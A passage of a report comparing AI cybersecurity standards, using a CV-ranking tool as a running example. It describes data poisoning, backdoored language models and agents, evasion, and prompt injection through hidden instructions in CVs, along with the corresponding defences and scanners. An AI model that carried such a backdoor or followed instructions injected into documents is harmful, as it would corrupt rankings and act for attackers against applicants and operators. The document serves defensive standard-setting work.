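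The specification should also require a named person to accept the residual risk. CEN-CENELEC's risk management draft has clauses on management responsibilities and staff competence, and defines top management as those who direct and control the provider at the highest level. The person who signs needs the power to delay a release and shouldn't be the engineer who designed the defence. They should record what they accepted, why and until when. The employer needs this record, or at least a summary, to decide how much to rely on the ranking. Neither the signer nor the employer can consent on behalf of the applicants, which is a good reason to let an authority read the record.

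Finally, a specification needs to list the events that trigger a review. Article 9 requires regular reviews but doesn't specify any such events. ETSI requires a new analysis after a change to the system, including the addition of a defence, because defences have their own vulnerabilities. Its cycle also includes changes outside the system. For the CV tool, sensible triggers would include a new underlying language model, a new permission or data source, a security incident, and the publication of an attack that works on similar tools.

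A full review after every update would be impractical for a tool that retrains every week, so the vendor could check routine updates automatically and keep the full review for larger changes. It should also reopen the risk register when observed figures differ from its estimates. If it estimates that 100 doctored CVs arrive each year and that its filter stops 80 of them, it should expect to block about seven a month. If it blocks 30 in a month, the estimate of 100 is probably out of date, and so is any decision that relied on it.

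## How can the learning algorithm itself be protected?

A risk register can show the CV vendor which attacks to deal with first, but the vendor still has to choose its defences. The most dependable ones control what goes into the model, keep an earlier version ready and limit what the model can do, all without changing the model itself. Training a model to resist attack is harder, usually reduces accuracy, and comes with a mathematical guarantee only in narrow cases.

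### Kinds of attack and kinds of measure

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. NIST's taxonomy (2025) classifies these attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Most applicants know even less about the CV tool, since they never see their ranking. But a defence that relies on attackers' ignorance may fail if the model is leaked, so researchers also test defences against white-box attackers.

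NIST also explains why a standard can't prescribe a proven defence. Cryptographers can formally prove that some of their methods are secure under certain conditions, but nobody has comparable proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use. Developers therefore mostly adopt defences that appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, sets out its measures in clause 10. It goes through the five groups of measures, from prevention to control, separately for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Threats to generative AI, which includes language models, have a single undivided section. Prompt injection fits the five-part scheme just as well, though. Here is one way to fill in the scheme for the CV tool:

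| Attack | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Restrict who can give feedback | Rank the same test CVs after every update | Stop retraining | Restore an earlier model | Cap each recruiter's influence |
| Model poisoning | Check the supplier's signature | Scan the model and its files | Take the model out of use | Install a clean version | Limit the model's permissions |
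| Evasion | Train on adversarial examples | Flag unusual inputs | Send them to a person | Retrain on the new examples | Require a second check |
| Prompt injection | Keep CV text apart from instructions | Scan for hidden text | Set the CV aside | Undo changes and rank again | Limit permissions, require approval |
| Confidentiality attack | Limit what the model learns about one person | Watch for unusual queries and transfers | Block the account | Change leaked passwords, retrain if necessary | Give less detailed outputs |

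### Data poisoning

Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit its examples, so anyone who can add or change those examples can influence the result. NIST distinguishes poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning aimed at particular cases. General poisoning usually shows up in ordinary performance measures, but targeted poisoning is much harder to find. For example, a saboteur giving feedback might mark down only the graduates of one small university.

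Poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. NIST describes three cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted within 24 hours in 2016; Google's spam filter for Gmail; and VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. All three systems kept learning from outsiders' data after release. The CV tool also keeps learning from recruiters' feedback, although recruiters have accounts and can be identified.

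A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. That would make large models fairly safe, because they train on so much text that an attacker would have to poison a large amount of it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to try to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

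At every model size, 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates noticeably worse text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The CV vendor therefore can't count on diluting poisoned applications by collecting more clean ones.

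The study is limited because gibberish is a simple behaviour and further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a backdoor in an AI agent. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and poisoned at most 0.1% of the tokens. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

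The backdoor survived, and at the 0.1% rate the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. When the trigger was a rare string inside other material, the figure was 10.5%. The rates for a single attempt are lower. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of outputs. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a buyer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

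However, this attack took far more than 250 documents, as the 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. A small absolute number of documents, such as 250, can therefore be enough for a simple behaviour, but not for every kind of sabotage.

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that text posted in public comment sections ends up there. The researchers examined 181,857 web pages and simulated the attack without posting anything. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages; 71.9% of the simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker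 would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents.

The filters hardly distinguished poison from ordinary conversation because they rejected most pages with comments. They removed more than 94% of the planted comments that reached them, but also 92.8% of pages with genuine comments.

The two follow-ups found opposite effects of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that larger models lost more of it during clean training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The planted behaviours differed, and neither team trained a model close to the size of today's leading ones. A standard shouldn't assume that later training will remove planted behaviours.

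The CV vendor can protect its own data by restricting feedback to verified recruiters and capping how much any one of them can influence an update. It can also filter out examples that differ from the rest or that make the model worse when added. NIST notes that such filtering works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, a case other measures would probably catch anyway.

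A more rigorous defence splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. Suppose the vendor trains 50 models on 800 applications each, and they vote 35 to 15 that an applicant is suitable. One poisoned application can affect only one model, so nine could shift the vote to 26 to 24 at worst, and an attacker would need at least ten to change the result. This guarantee requires training each model on only 800 examples and running all 50 for every CV. It fails if all 50 start from the same poisoned language model.

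### Records, signatures and a way back

Provenance, the recorded history that makes data and components traceable, relies on two well-established tools. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash. A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. Both take little computation, but someone has to guard the signing keys.

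If the vendor recorded a hash of each of its 40,000 applications when it approved them, it could confirm before each training run that nobody had altered them since. The hashes wouldn't show whether an application was already poisoned when the vendor approved it, because a poisoned document also has a valid hash. Signatures have the same limit, since a careless supplier can sign a poisoned model.

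An inventory of AI components, often called an AI bill of materials, lists each model, dataset and software library in a product, with its version, supplier and hash. It is most useful when a component turns out to have a problem. If a researcher discovers a backdoor in version 3 of a language model, a vendor with an inventory can find out in minutes which of its products contain that version. Keeping an inventory mostly takes staff time, but it also requires cooperation from suppliers. The CV vendor, for example, can list its third-party language model but needs the supplier to list the data used to train it.

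To recover from false feedback, a vendor needs saved models, dated feedback and a record of who gave it. Suppose a saboteur starts giving false feedback in March and the vendor notices in June. The May model is already affected, so the vendor has to go back to February's model and retrain it on feedback that it has checked. NIST also describes research on "poison forensics", which traces a harmful result back to the training examples that caused it.

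Old models may contain personal data, so keeping them conflicts with deleting applicants' information. The vendor could settle this by keeping old models for longer than it normally takes to notice poisoning, but no longer than its privacy duties allow.

Restoring a clean model is much better than trying to repair a poisoned one. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports attempts to remove a backdoor from a model that finds documents for a search agent. The researchers retrained the model on 27,500 clean examples, in some cases after removing 30% of its parameters, but it still performed much worse when the trigger was present. In another test, they planted a second backdoor and successfully removed it, hoping this would also remove the original, but the original remained.

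### Model poisoning

Most companies build on a language model that someone else trained, and they inherit any hidden behaviour it has. Developers can also use federated learning, in which several participants train copies of a model and send updates to a central server. One malicious participant can then affect everyone. The server can exclude suspicious updates or limit their size, but NIST reports that these measures usually reduce accuracy and don't solve the problem completely.

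A downloaded model's files may contain malicious code that runs when somebody loads them, and conventional malware scanners are the first defence against this. The model's parameters may also contain a backdoor, which malware scanners can't detect. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for these backdoors.

The scanner relies on three observations about backdoored models. A trigger attracts an unusual share of the model's attention, meaning the weight it gives to each part of the input. The model tends to reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples it learned from. A partial or slightly wrong trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact one. The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, looks for suspicious strings and ranks them as possible triggers. It needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor and no extra training,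 but it needs the model's files, so a vendor that reaches its language model only through the supplier's API can't use it.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Those backdoors all produced a fixed output, and the scanner is less reliable when the output varies, such as when a trigger makes a model write insecure code.

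Triggers based on meaning are also hard to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in a fictional world. In a test of the scanner's premise, the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor.

False alarms matter as much as missed backdoors, since most models are presumably clean. *TokenScanner* (2026), which detects backdoors in small add-ons for image generators, caught 96.55% of the backdoored add-ons and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the clean ones. If 10 of every 1,000 add-ons had a backdoor, the scanner would flag nearly all of them along with about 108 clean ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

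Backdoor detection can also depend on details unrelated to security. A detection method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) at first flagged two of six clean models, apparently because their developers had trained them at a slower rate. A corrected version flagged none. The researchers found the error only because they tried a second way of training, which an assessor might not think to do.

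Even a much better scanner couldn't prove that a model is free of backdoors. NIST cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. The CV vendor should still scan a downloaded model, because scanning takes fairly little effort and a finding would be valuable. But it should also limit the model's permissions in case the scan missed something.

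### Evasion

A model learns whichever patterns predict the right answer in its training data, including some that mean nothing to a person. A change to an input that is too small for a person to see can disturb those patterns and alter the output. The clearest examples involve images. The European Commission's guidelines describe a high-risk tool that tests would-be pilots through a camera. If that tool classified each image as "alert" or "not alert", such a change could switch the result.

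Adversarial training prepares a model for such changes. For each training image, the developer searches for the small change that would cause the largest error, then trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. As a formula, the developer looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

max L(f_θ(x + d), y), taken over all changes d no larger than r

where x is the image, y the correct answer, f_θ the model and L the size of its error. The inner search is expensive. If it takes ten steps per image, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation. The model usually also becomes less accurate on unaltered images, and it learns to resist only the kinds of change that the developer included.

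Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee. Instead of classifying an image once, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each and takes the most common answer. A small change by an attacker can't shift the votes very far, because the noisy copies of the original and the altered image largely overlap. The answer provably stays the same for any change smaller than the certified radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

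Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is the probability of the most common answer under noise, and pB is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. In practice, developers cautiously estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies.

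Adding more noise doesn't always increase protection. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius if the votes stayed the same, but noise makes images harder to classify. If the leading answer's share fell from 90% to 74% and the runner-up's rose to 26%, the radius would return to about 0.64, and the tool would probably be less accurate.

The radius is a distance, calculated by squaring the change to every colour value in the image, adding the squares and taking the square root. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows a large change to one value or tiny changes to many. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. No human viewer would notice if each of them changed by one brightness level out of the usual 256, but the distance would be about 1.5, well outside the guarantee.

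The guarantee also applies to only one image at a time, and some images get no certificate. A certified answer is stable but can still be wrong. The guarantee covers changes to many pixels, such as those from a different camera angle, only if they fall within the radius. It doesn't protect against poisoning or theft. It suits the CV tool poorly because this kind of noise has no direct equivalent in words, and adding a sentence isn't comparable to slightly changing an image's brightness.

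Real attackers may not make the changes that researchers have prepared for. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple image edits rather than mathematically optimised noise. The detector had passed these pages on to human analysts, which is effective as long as the analysts have time to review them all.

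Formal verification, a third approach, proves mathematically that no change within a given range can alter the output. It can be more precise than smoothing but demands so much computation that it is hard to apply to large models. According to NIST, these three approaches have held up best, while many other published defences failed against stronger attacks, including 13 that researchers defeated in one study. As of March 2025, NIST still considered it an open problem to design a model that resists evasion without losing accuracy.

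### Prompt injection

A language model learns to follow instructions by training on examples of requests and useful answers, but it doesn't reliably learn whose instructions to follow. CEN-CENELEC's draft calls prompt injection direct if the attacker gives instructions to the system itself, and indirect if the instructions are in material the system reads later. An instruction hidden in a CV is indirect because the recruiter is the user and the CV is only material to process.

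NIST lists direct prompt injection under four of its five headings for attacks on generative AI: availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. It falls under so many because its effect depends less on the model than on what the model can access. The main defences are therefore to separate trusted from untrusted input and to limit the model's permissions.

The vendor can attempt the separation inside the prompt by marking the CV as material to analyse and choosing a model trained to prioritise the vendor's instructions. This takes little effort and probably stops many crude attacks, but the model may still follow an instruction in the CV.

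A stricter design uses software to keep instructions hidden in a CV away from the model that ranks applicants. One model, with no access to the database, reads the CV and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience. Ordinary code checks that the number of years is between 0 and 60. A second model ranks the applicants from the forms without receiving the CVs. A hidden instruction can't pass through a field that accepts only a number, but it could still make the first model enter 20 years instead of 2. Recruiters would therefore have to check important entries for the top candidates. The ranking also leaves out anything that doesn't fit the form, including an unusual career that might have made someone the best applicant.

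Limits on permissions work regardless of how the model behaves. If the tool's database account can add a ranking but can't edit or delete records, no CV can make the tool delete a record. These limits make the tool less convenient to use. Requiring human approval does too, and a recruiter who has to approve 200 changes a day may stop reading them.

The same limits help against a backdoor, since a poisoned agent also has to act before it can do damage. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in a closed environment, allowing only approved commands, screening actions before they happen and asking a person to confirm the risky ones. Their experiment shows the need for these measures but didn't test how well they work. The case for limiting permissions doesn't depend much on such tests, because the database enforces the limit whatever the model produces. Screening needs its own evidence, because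 a second model that judges whether an action looks safe can also make mistakes.

None of this protects the ranking itself, which the tool has to produce from what applicants write. To protect it, the vendor can scan CVs for text that a human reader wouldn't see, and recruiters can read a random sample of low-ranked CVs as well as those at the top.

### Confidentiality attacks

Models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones, and they memorise some of the training examples. An attacker can therefore sometimes tell whose records a model was trained on, which is called membership inference. Encrypting the data during training doesn't prevent this, because the information leaks later through the finished model's outputs.

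Differential privacy limits how much a model can depend on any one record. Imagine training the CV tool twice, once with a particular application and once without it. A training method M is differentially private if, for any such pair of datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means the two models are hard to tell apart. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit doesn't hold. Developers usually provide this guarantee by capping each example's influence on the parameters and adding random noise during training.

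The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S be the results that lead an attacker to conclude "this person was in the data". For people who were in it, the probability of S is the attacker's true-positive rate. For people who weren't, it is the false-positive rate. So:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

For an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate, with negligible δ, the limits are:

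| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | No limit, since the formula gives more than 100% |

Suppose an attacker tests the 40,000 people whose applications trained the CV tool and 40,000 others. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly names about 400 of the others, a false-positive rate of 1%, can correctly identify at most about 1,090 applicants, which is barely useful for blackmail. With ε = 8, the formula guarantees nothing at that rate. For a very cautious attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the formula still limits correct identifications to about 30% of the applicants. The actual leak may be much smaller than the limit allows, but the vendor would need tests to show that.

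What counts as one record matters as much as ε. If the vendor protects each application separately with ε = 1, someone who applied five times is protected only at about ε = 5, which guarantees almost nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. The vendor should therefore treat everything from one applicant as a single record. A product described as "differentially private" could offer strong protection or almost none, unless the vendor also states ε and what counts as a record.

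Strong protection reduces accuracy, especially for unusual applicants, because a method that hides each individual's influence also learns less from rare cases. This could make a recruitment tool less fair. But the cap on individual influence also offers some protection against targeted poisoning.

Differential privacy protects the people in the training data but not the model. A competitor could still copy the CV tool's behaviour by sending it many inputs and training a new model on the answers. The vendor can limit the number of queries, watch for unusual patterns and return a rank instead of an exact score. But honest employers submit thousands of CVs, so a limit high enough for them could also let a competitor collect enough answers over time. Instructions in the system prompt may also leak, so the simplest protection is to keep passwords and other secrets out of it.

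Vendors protect the parameters themselves from theft mainly through ordinary security. The vendor can keep few copies, encrypt them, restrict who can export them and raise an alarm when somebody transfers an unusually large file. RAND's security levels can help it decide how strict these measures should be. Prevention matters most because nobody can recall a stolen copy, which keeps working after the vendor blocks the thief's account. CEN-CENELEC's draft leaves ordinary security to other standards, so the vendor can't rely on the draft alone to prevent this kind of theft.

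### Which measures are ready to become requirements?

A measure is suitable as a mandatory requirement ("shall") in a standard if it is useful in nearly every AI system and an assessor can check that the provider has taken it. Measures that help only in some systems, or whose drawbacks depend heavily on how the system is used, belong in guidance. The rest are goals that nobody yet knows how to reach reliably.

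| Attack | Ready for "shall" | Fit for guidance | Still research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Record data sources, control changes, keep a model to restore | Filtering, voting among separately trained models | Reliable detection of targeted poisoning |
| Model poisoning | Keep a component inventory, verify hashes and signatures, scan files for malware | Backdoor scanners | Proof that a model has no backdoor, removal of unknown backdoors |
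| Evasion | Provide a manual fallback for doubtful results | Adversarial training, smoothing for images and sensor data | Resistance without loss of accuracy, useful guarantees for free text |
| Prompt injection | Limit permissions, require approval for actions that are hard to reverse | Marking untrusted text, fixed forms between models, scanning | Models that reliably ignore instructions in documents |
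| Confidentiality attack | Control access to parameters and encrypt them, keep passwords out of prompts | Differential privacy, query limits | Strong privacy with little loss of accuracy in large models |

Some entries could move with careful wording. A standard can't sensibly require every provider to use differential privacy, but it could require anyone who claims to use it to state ε, δ and what counts as one record. Similarly, it could require anyone who claims to use smoothing to state the radius, the distance measure and the share of inputs that receive a certificate. The mathematics behind both methods is settled, but it is uncertain whether a given product can apply either one strongly enough and remain practical.

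In their 2023 report for ENISA, Bezombes and colleagues judged that many defences specific to machine learning were still immature. Many of the defences in the right-hand column still are. Backdoor scanners for language models are now practical enough to recommend, but the evidence on poisoning is more worrying than before, because attackers may need far fewer documents than people had assumed.

The judgement is weaker as a reason to delay requirements. Hashes, signatures, access controls, backups and limited permissions were all mature in 2023, and they make up most of the "shall" column. The tools for traceability also already exist, so more research will not fix the poor traceability that Bezombes and colleagues found in practice. A requirement might fix it, provided it also applies to the suppliers of language models.

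## How do the published AI security specifications compare?

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, is the closest so far to a fixed baseline, a minimum that applies to every AI system. It already requires many of the mature measures, including inventories, hashes and limited permissions. An outsider could check compliance with it more easily than with the other specifications, although about a third of its provisions are only recommendations. ISO/IEC 27090 contains only guidance. Two American drafts help organisations set their own priorities and choose from a catalogue of security controls, and a Spanish guide explains how to meet Article 15 of the AI Act.

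### From a British code to a European standard

The text began as a voluntary code from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which built on guidelines the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023. According to DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 80% of respondents to a 2024 consultation endorsed the plan, and support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. Respondents were self-selected, so these figures are weak evidence of what the wider industry thought. DSIT argued that companies needed to know the minimum expected of them, and that AI carries risks ordinary software doesn't, such as data poisoning.

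DSIT published the code in January 2025 and submitted it to ETSI, which issued it in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI adopted it as a European standard on 8 December 2025, after a three-month approval procedure. The wording barely changed. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

ETSI says the standard is meant to support the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions. But the Estonian standards catalogue, EVS (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard, so following it gives the CV vendor no presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's draft, prEN 18282, is meant to provide that presumption.

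### Who has to do what

ETSI's 13 principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models, and most duties fall on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy or maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact.

The CV vendor is a developer, and so is the company that trained its language model. The employer is a system operator. The vendor may also be a system operator if it runs the tool for employers as a contractual service. The vendor and the employer both hold data, so both are probably data custodians, but only five provisions explicitly give data custodians duties.

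Job applicants hardly appear. ETSI's "end-users" are people who use the system, here mainly recruiters. ETSI also defines "affected entities", but as people and technologies that are *not* directly affected by AI systems or the resulting decisions. The "not" looks like a mistake, though DSIT's code has it as well. Even without the "not", only one provision mentions affected entities, and it merely recommends supporting them during and after an incident.

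### Where the requirements stop

ETSI (2025) counts 72 items under the 13 principles. Sorting them by their verbs gives this result:

| Phase | "Shall" only | Both verbs | "Should" only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 15 | 3 | 8 | 26 |
| Secure development | 21 | 1 | 9 | 31 |
| Secure deployment | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Secure end of life | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
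| Total | 45 | 4 | 23 | 72 |

Maintenance is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements. This is a poor fit for AI systems, which can change after release and face new attacks. On several subjects, ETSI requires an organisation to prepare or record something but only recommends the step that would make the preparation useful:

| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
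| Testing | Test before release and before deployment | Use independent testers, test again after a major update |
| Logs | Record what the system and its users do | Analyse the records |
| Recovery | Keep and test a recovery plan | Make sure a known good state can be restored |
| Training data | Document where public data came from and how the model uses it | Record the address and date of each source |

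Suppose somebody steals a recruiter's password in March and submits false feedback until June. The employer has to log every false rating, but it can meet all of ETSI's requirements without anyone looking at the log. Investigators could then use the log in June, but it would not have shortened the attack.

The recommendation on updates is not entirely clear, because ETSI also requires developers to test every system they release. A strict assessor could argue that a tool with a new language model is a newly released system and must therefore be tested. A vendor could reply that ETSI would not have needed a separate recommendation if the requirement already covered updates.

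Traceability has a similar gap. The language model's supplier must document its public training data and publish hashes of the components it provides, so the CV vendor can check that it received the right files. However, ETSI only recommends that developers share their documentation, and it names only system operators and data custodians as recipients, so the supplier could keep good records without showing them to the vendor.

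Some requirements are also easier to check than others. Anybody can see whether a vendor has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. But ETSI requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" without specifying which attacks or how often a defence may fail. No current language model would meet that requirement if it were taken literally. A separate specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformance.

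### Cost and corporate risk tolerance

Provision 5.1.3-1.3 requires system operators to weigh several factors when they choose controls, including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". DSIT's code has the same wording.

It is reasonable to mention cost, because every organisation has a limited security budget and a small employer can't adopt every possible defence. The difficulty is deciding whose risk tolerance counts. Having recruiters read a random sample of low-ranked CVs would help them notice a manipulated ranking, but it takes staff time. An employer could decide that the time would cost the company more than a few bad rankings and skip the check, and the applicants would have no say.

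The provision applies only to system operators, so a vendor that only develops the tool can't rely on it. It also doesn't override the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system to consider harm to people. But operators of systems outside the high-risk class have wide discretion. An assessor could see that a control was missing but would struggle to show that leaving it out broke the rule, especially because the provision doesn't require operators to record how they weighed the cost.

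### ISO/IEC 27090

The ISO/IEC 27090 guidance took four years to write and was published in October. According to the Serbian standards catalogue, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), it applies to organisations of every type and size that develop or use AI systems. IsecT's commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090*, lists at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. One clause of the guidance covers how defences interact with threats and with each other, and an annex maps attacks to assets and life-cycle stages.

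A list of separate requirements can easily leave out how defences interact. For example, detailed logs help a vendor investigate an attack, but they also create another copy of applicants' data to protect.

IsecT points out that the document addresses threats that concern the system's owner, rather than its users or third parties. For the CV tool, this again means that threats to applicants get little attention. The document also excludes attacks by AI systems on other AI systems, which could become a serious omission as companies connect their agents to each other.

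### NIST's two drafts

In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) propose priorities for the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Each outcome gets a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) for each of three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For securing AI systems, telling people what a system is for and where it fails gets a 1, setting and communicating risk tolerance gets a 2, and understanding the organisation's mission gets a 3.

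Megas and colleagues call these ratings subjective and expect organisations to adjust them to their own needs and risk tolerance. The profile can help a security manager plan a budget, but it has no pass-or-fail result. The comment period closed in January 2026 and NIST held working sessions in April and May, but NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the president ordered US agencies on 29 September 2026 to use in place of "artificial intelligence".

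NIST's other project produces control overlays, which adapt controls from its general catalogue, SP 800-53, to particular uses. In January, NIST (2026) released an outline for predictive AI with two example uses, one of which is almost the same as the CV tool. That system scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed, and learns from later interviews and hires.

The outline works through 11 controls and proposes another 48. NIST keeps the original wording of all 11 and explains how to apply each one to AI, in one case suggesting when to scan for vulnerabilities. This closely matches the 2023 recommendation by Bezombes and colleagues that standards bodies keep the existing software controls and add guidance.

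NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers detect SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in an ordinary form. This could catch a database command in a CV, but it might miss a hidden instruction to a language model, which may be a plain English sentence. The CV vendor would therefore also need the planned overlay for generative AI.

NIST aimed to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026, but as of 20 October, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed nothing newer than the January outline.

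### Spain's guide to Article 15

AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, wrote its cybersecurity guide to help providers and deployers of high-risk systems until harmonised standards are ready. The guide isn't binding and covers only security specific to AI. It includes a self-assessment questionnaire, and AESIA warns that its list of threats isn't complete.

AESIA's method starts with a risk to people's rights, links it to a vulnerability in the system, and ends with evidence that the provider has applied a suitable control. For the CV vendor, the risk might be that an applicant is unfairly rejected, and the vulnerability that the model follows instructions in documents. The vendor would then show that it uses the fixed form to keep CV text from reaching the ranking model.

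### The specifications side by side

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, needs separate treatment because its developer can't limit queries to other people's copies or force users to install updates.

| Specification | Form | Addressee | AI agents | Open-weight models | Could an outsider verify compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline | Developers, system operators, data custodians | No provision names them, but limits on permissions apply | In scope, with some provisions "less applicable" | Partly, since some requirements are precise |
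| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Covers prompt injection, excludes AI attacking AI | Advice on poisoning applies, advice on theft mostly doesn't | No, it has no requirements |
| NIST profile (draft) | Risk-based priorities | Any organisation | Lists agents among the components to secure | Applies whether a firm builds or buys its AI | No, each organisation sets its own priorities |
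| NIST overlays (draft) | Control catalogue | Organisations with a security programme | Two planned uses, in the last volume | Separates models run in-house from hosted ones | Yes, but against values the organisation chose |
| AESIA's guide | Guidance on a risk-based process | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Covered if high-risk | Warns about open-source components | Only through the organisation's own answers and records |

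According to the programme from ETSI (2026), Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's AI security committee, presented EN 304 223 as the baseline for agents in an October 2026 talk. The standard's main protection for agents is that a system should have only the permissions it needs. This would stop an agent that pays invoices from deleting customer records, but the agent would keep the permission to make payments, which is the one a fraudster wants most. ETSI recommends building in human oversight but does not require approval for each payment.

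NIST's January outline applies least privilege to agents as well as people, and suggests giving automated services their own identities instead of shared accounts. If every agent in a company used the same account, investigators could not tell which one had made a fraudulent payment.

ETSI's treatment of open-weight models is unfinished. One provision refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for rules on open source, but that clause doesn't mention it. ETSI leaves the details to a companion guide, which began as Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, a set of scenarios and possible solutions for DSIT's British code. In practice, whoever downloads the model does much of the work. They have to run their own evaluations, and a system operator that chooses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing. DSIT's code suggests that companies that offer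 models without developing or deploying them are probably out of scope, which could exempt a website that only hosts downloads.

### A fixed baseline or a risk-based process

A fixed baseline is clear and fairly easy to apply. A small vendor can go through ETSI's list without estimating any probabilities, and a customer can ask whether the vendor has done each item. The baseline also protects people from the vendor's bad estimates.

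Poisoned feedback was by far the larger of the two risks in the CV tool's risk register, with an estimated 2% chance of happening each year. If the vendor had guessed 0.01% instead, it would have expected only 2 altered rankings a year from poisoning, and a purely risk-based process might have let it ignore the attack. ETSI requires checks on new data whenever developers revise a model in response to feedback, regardless of the estimated likelihood of an attack.

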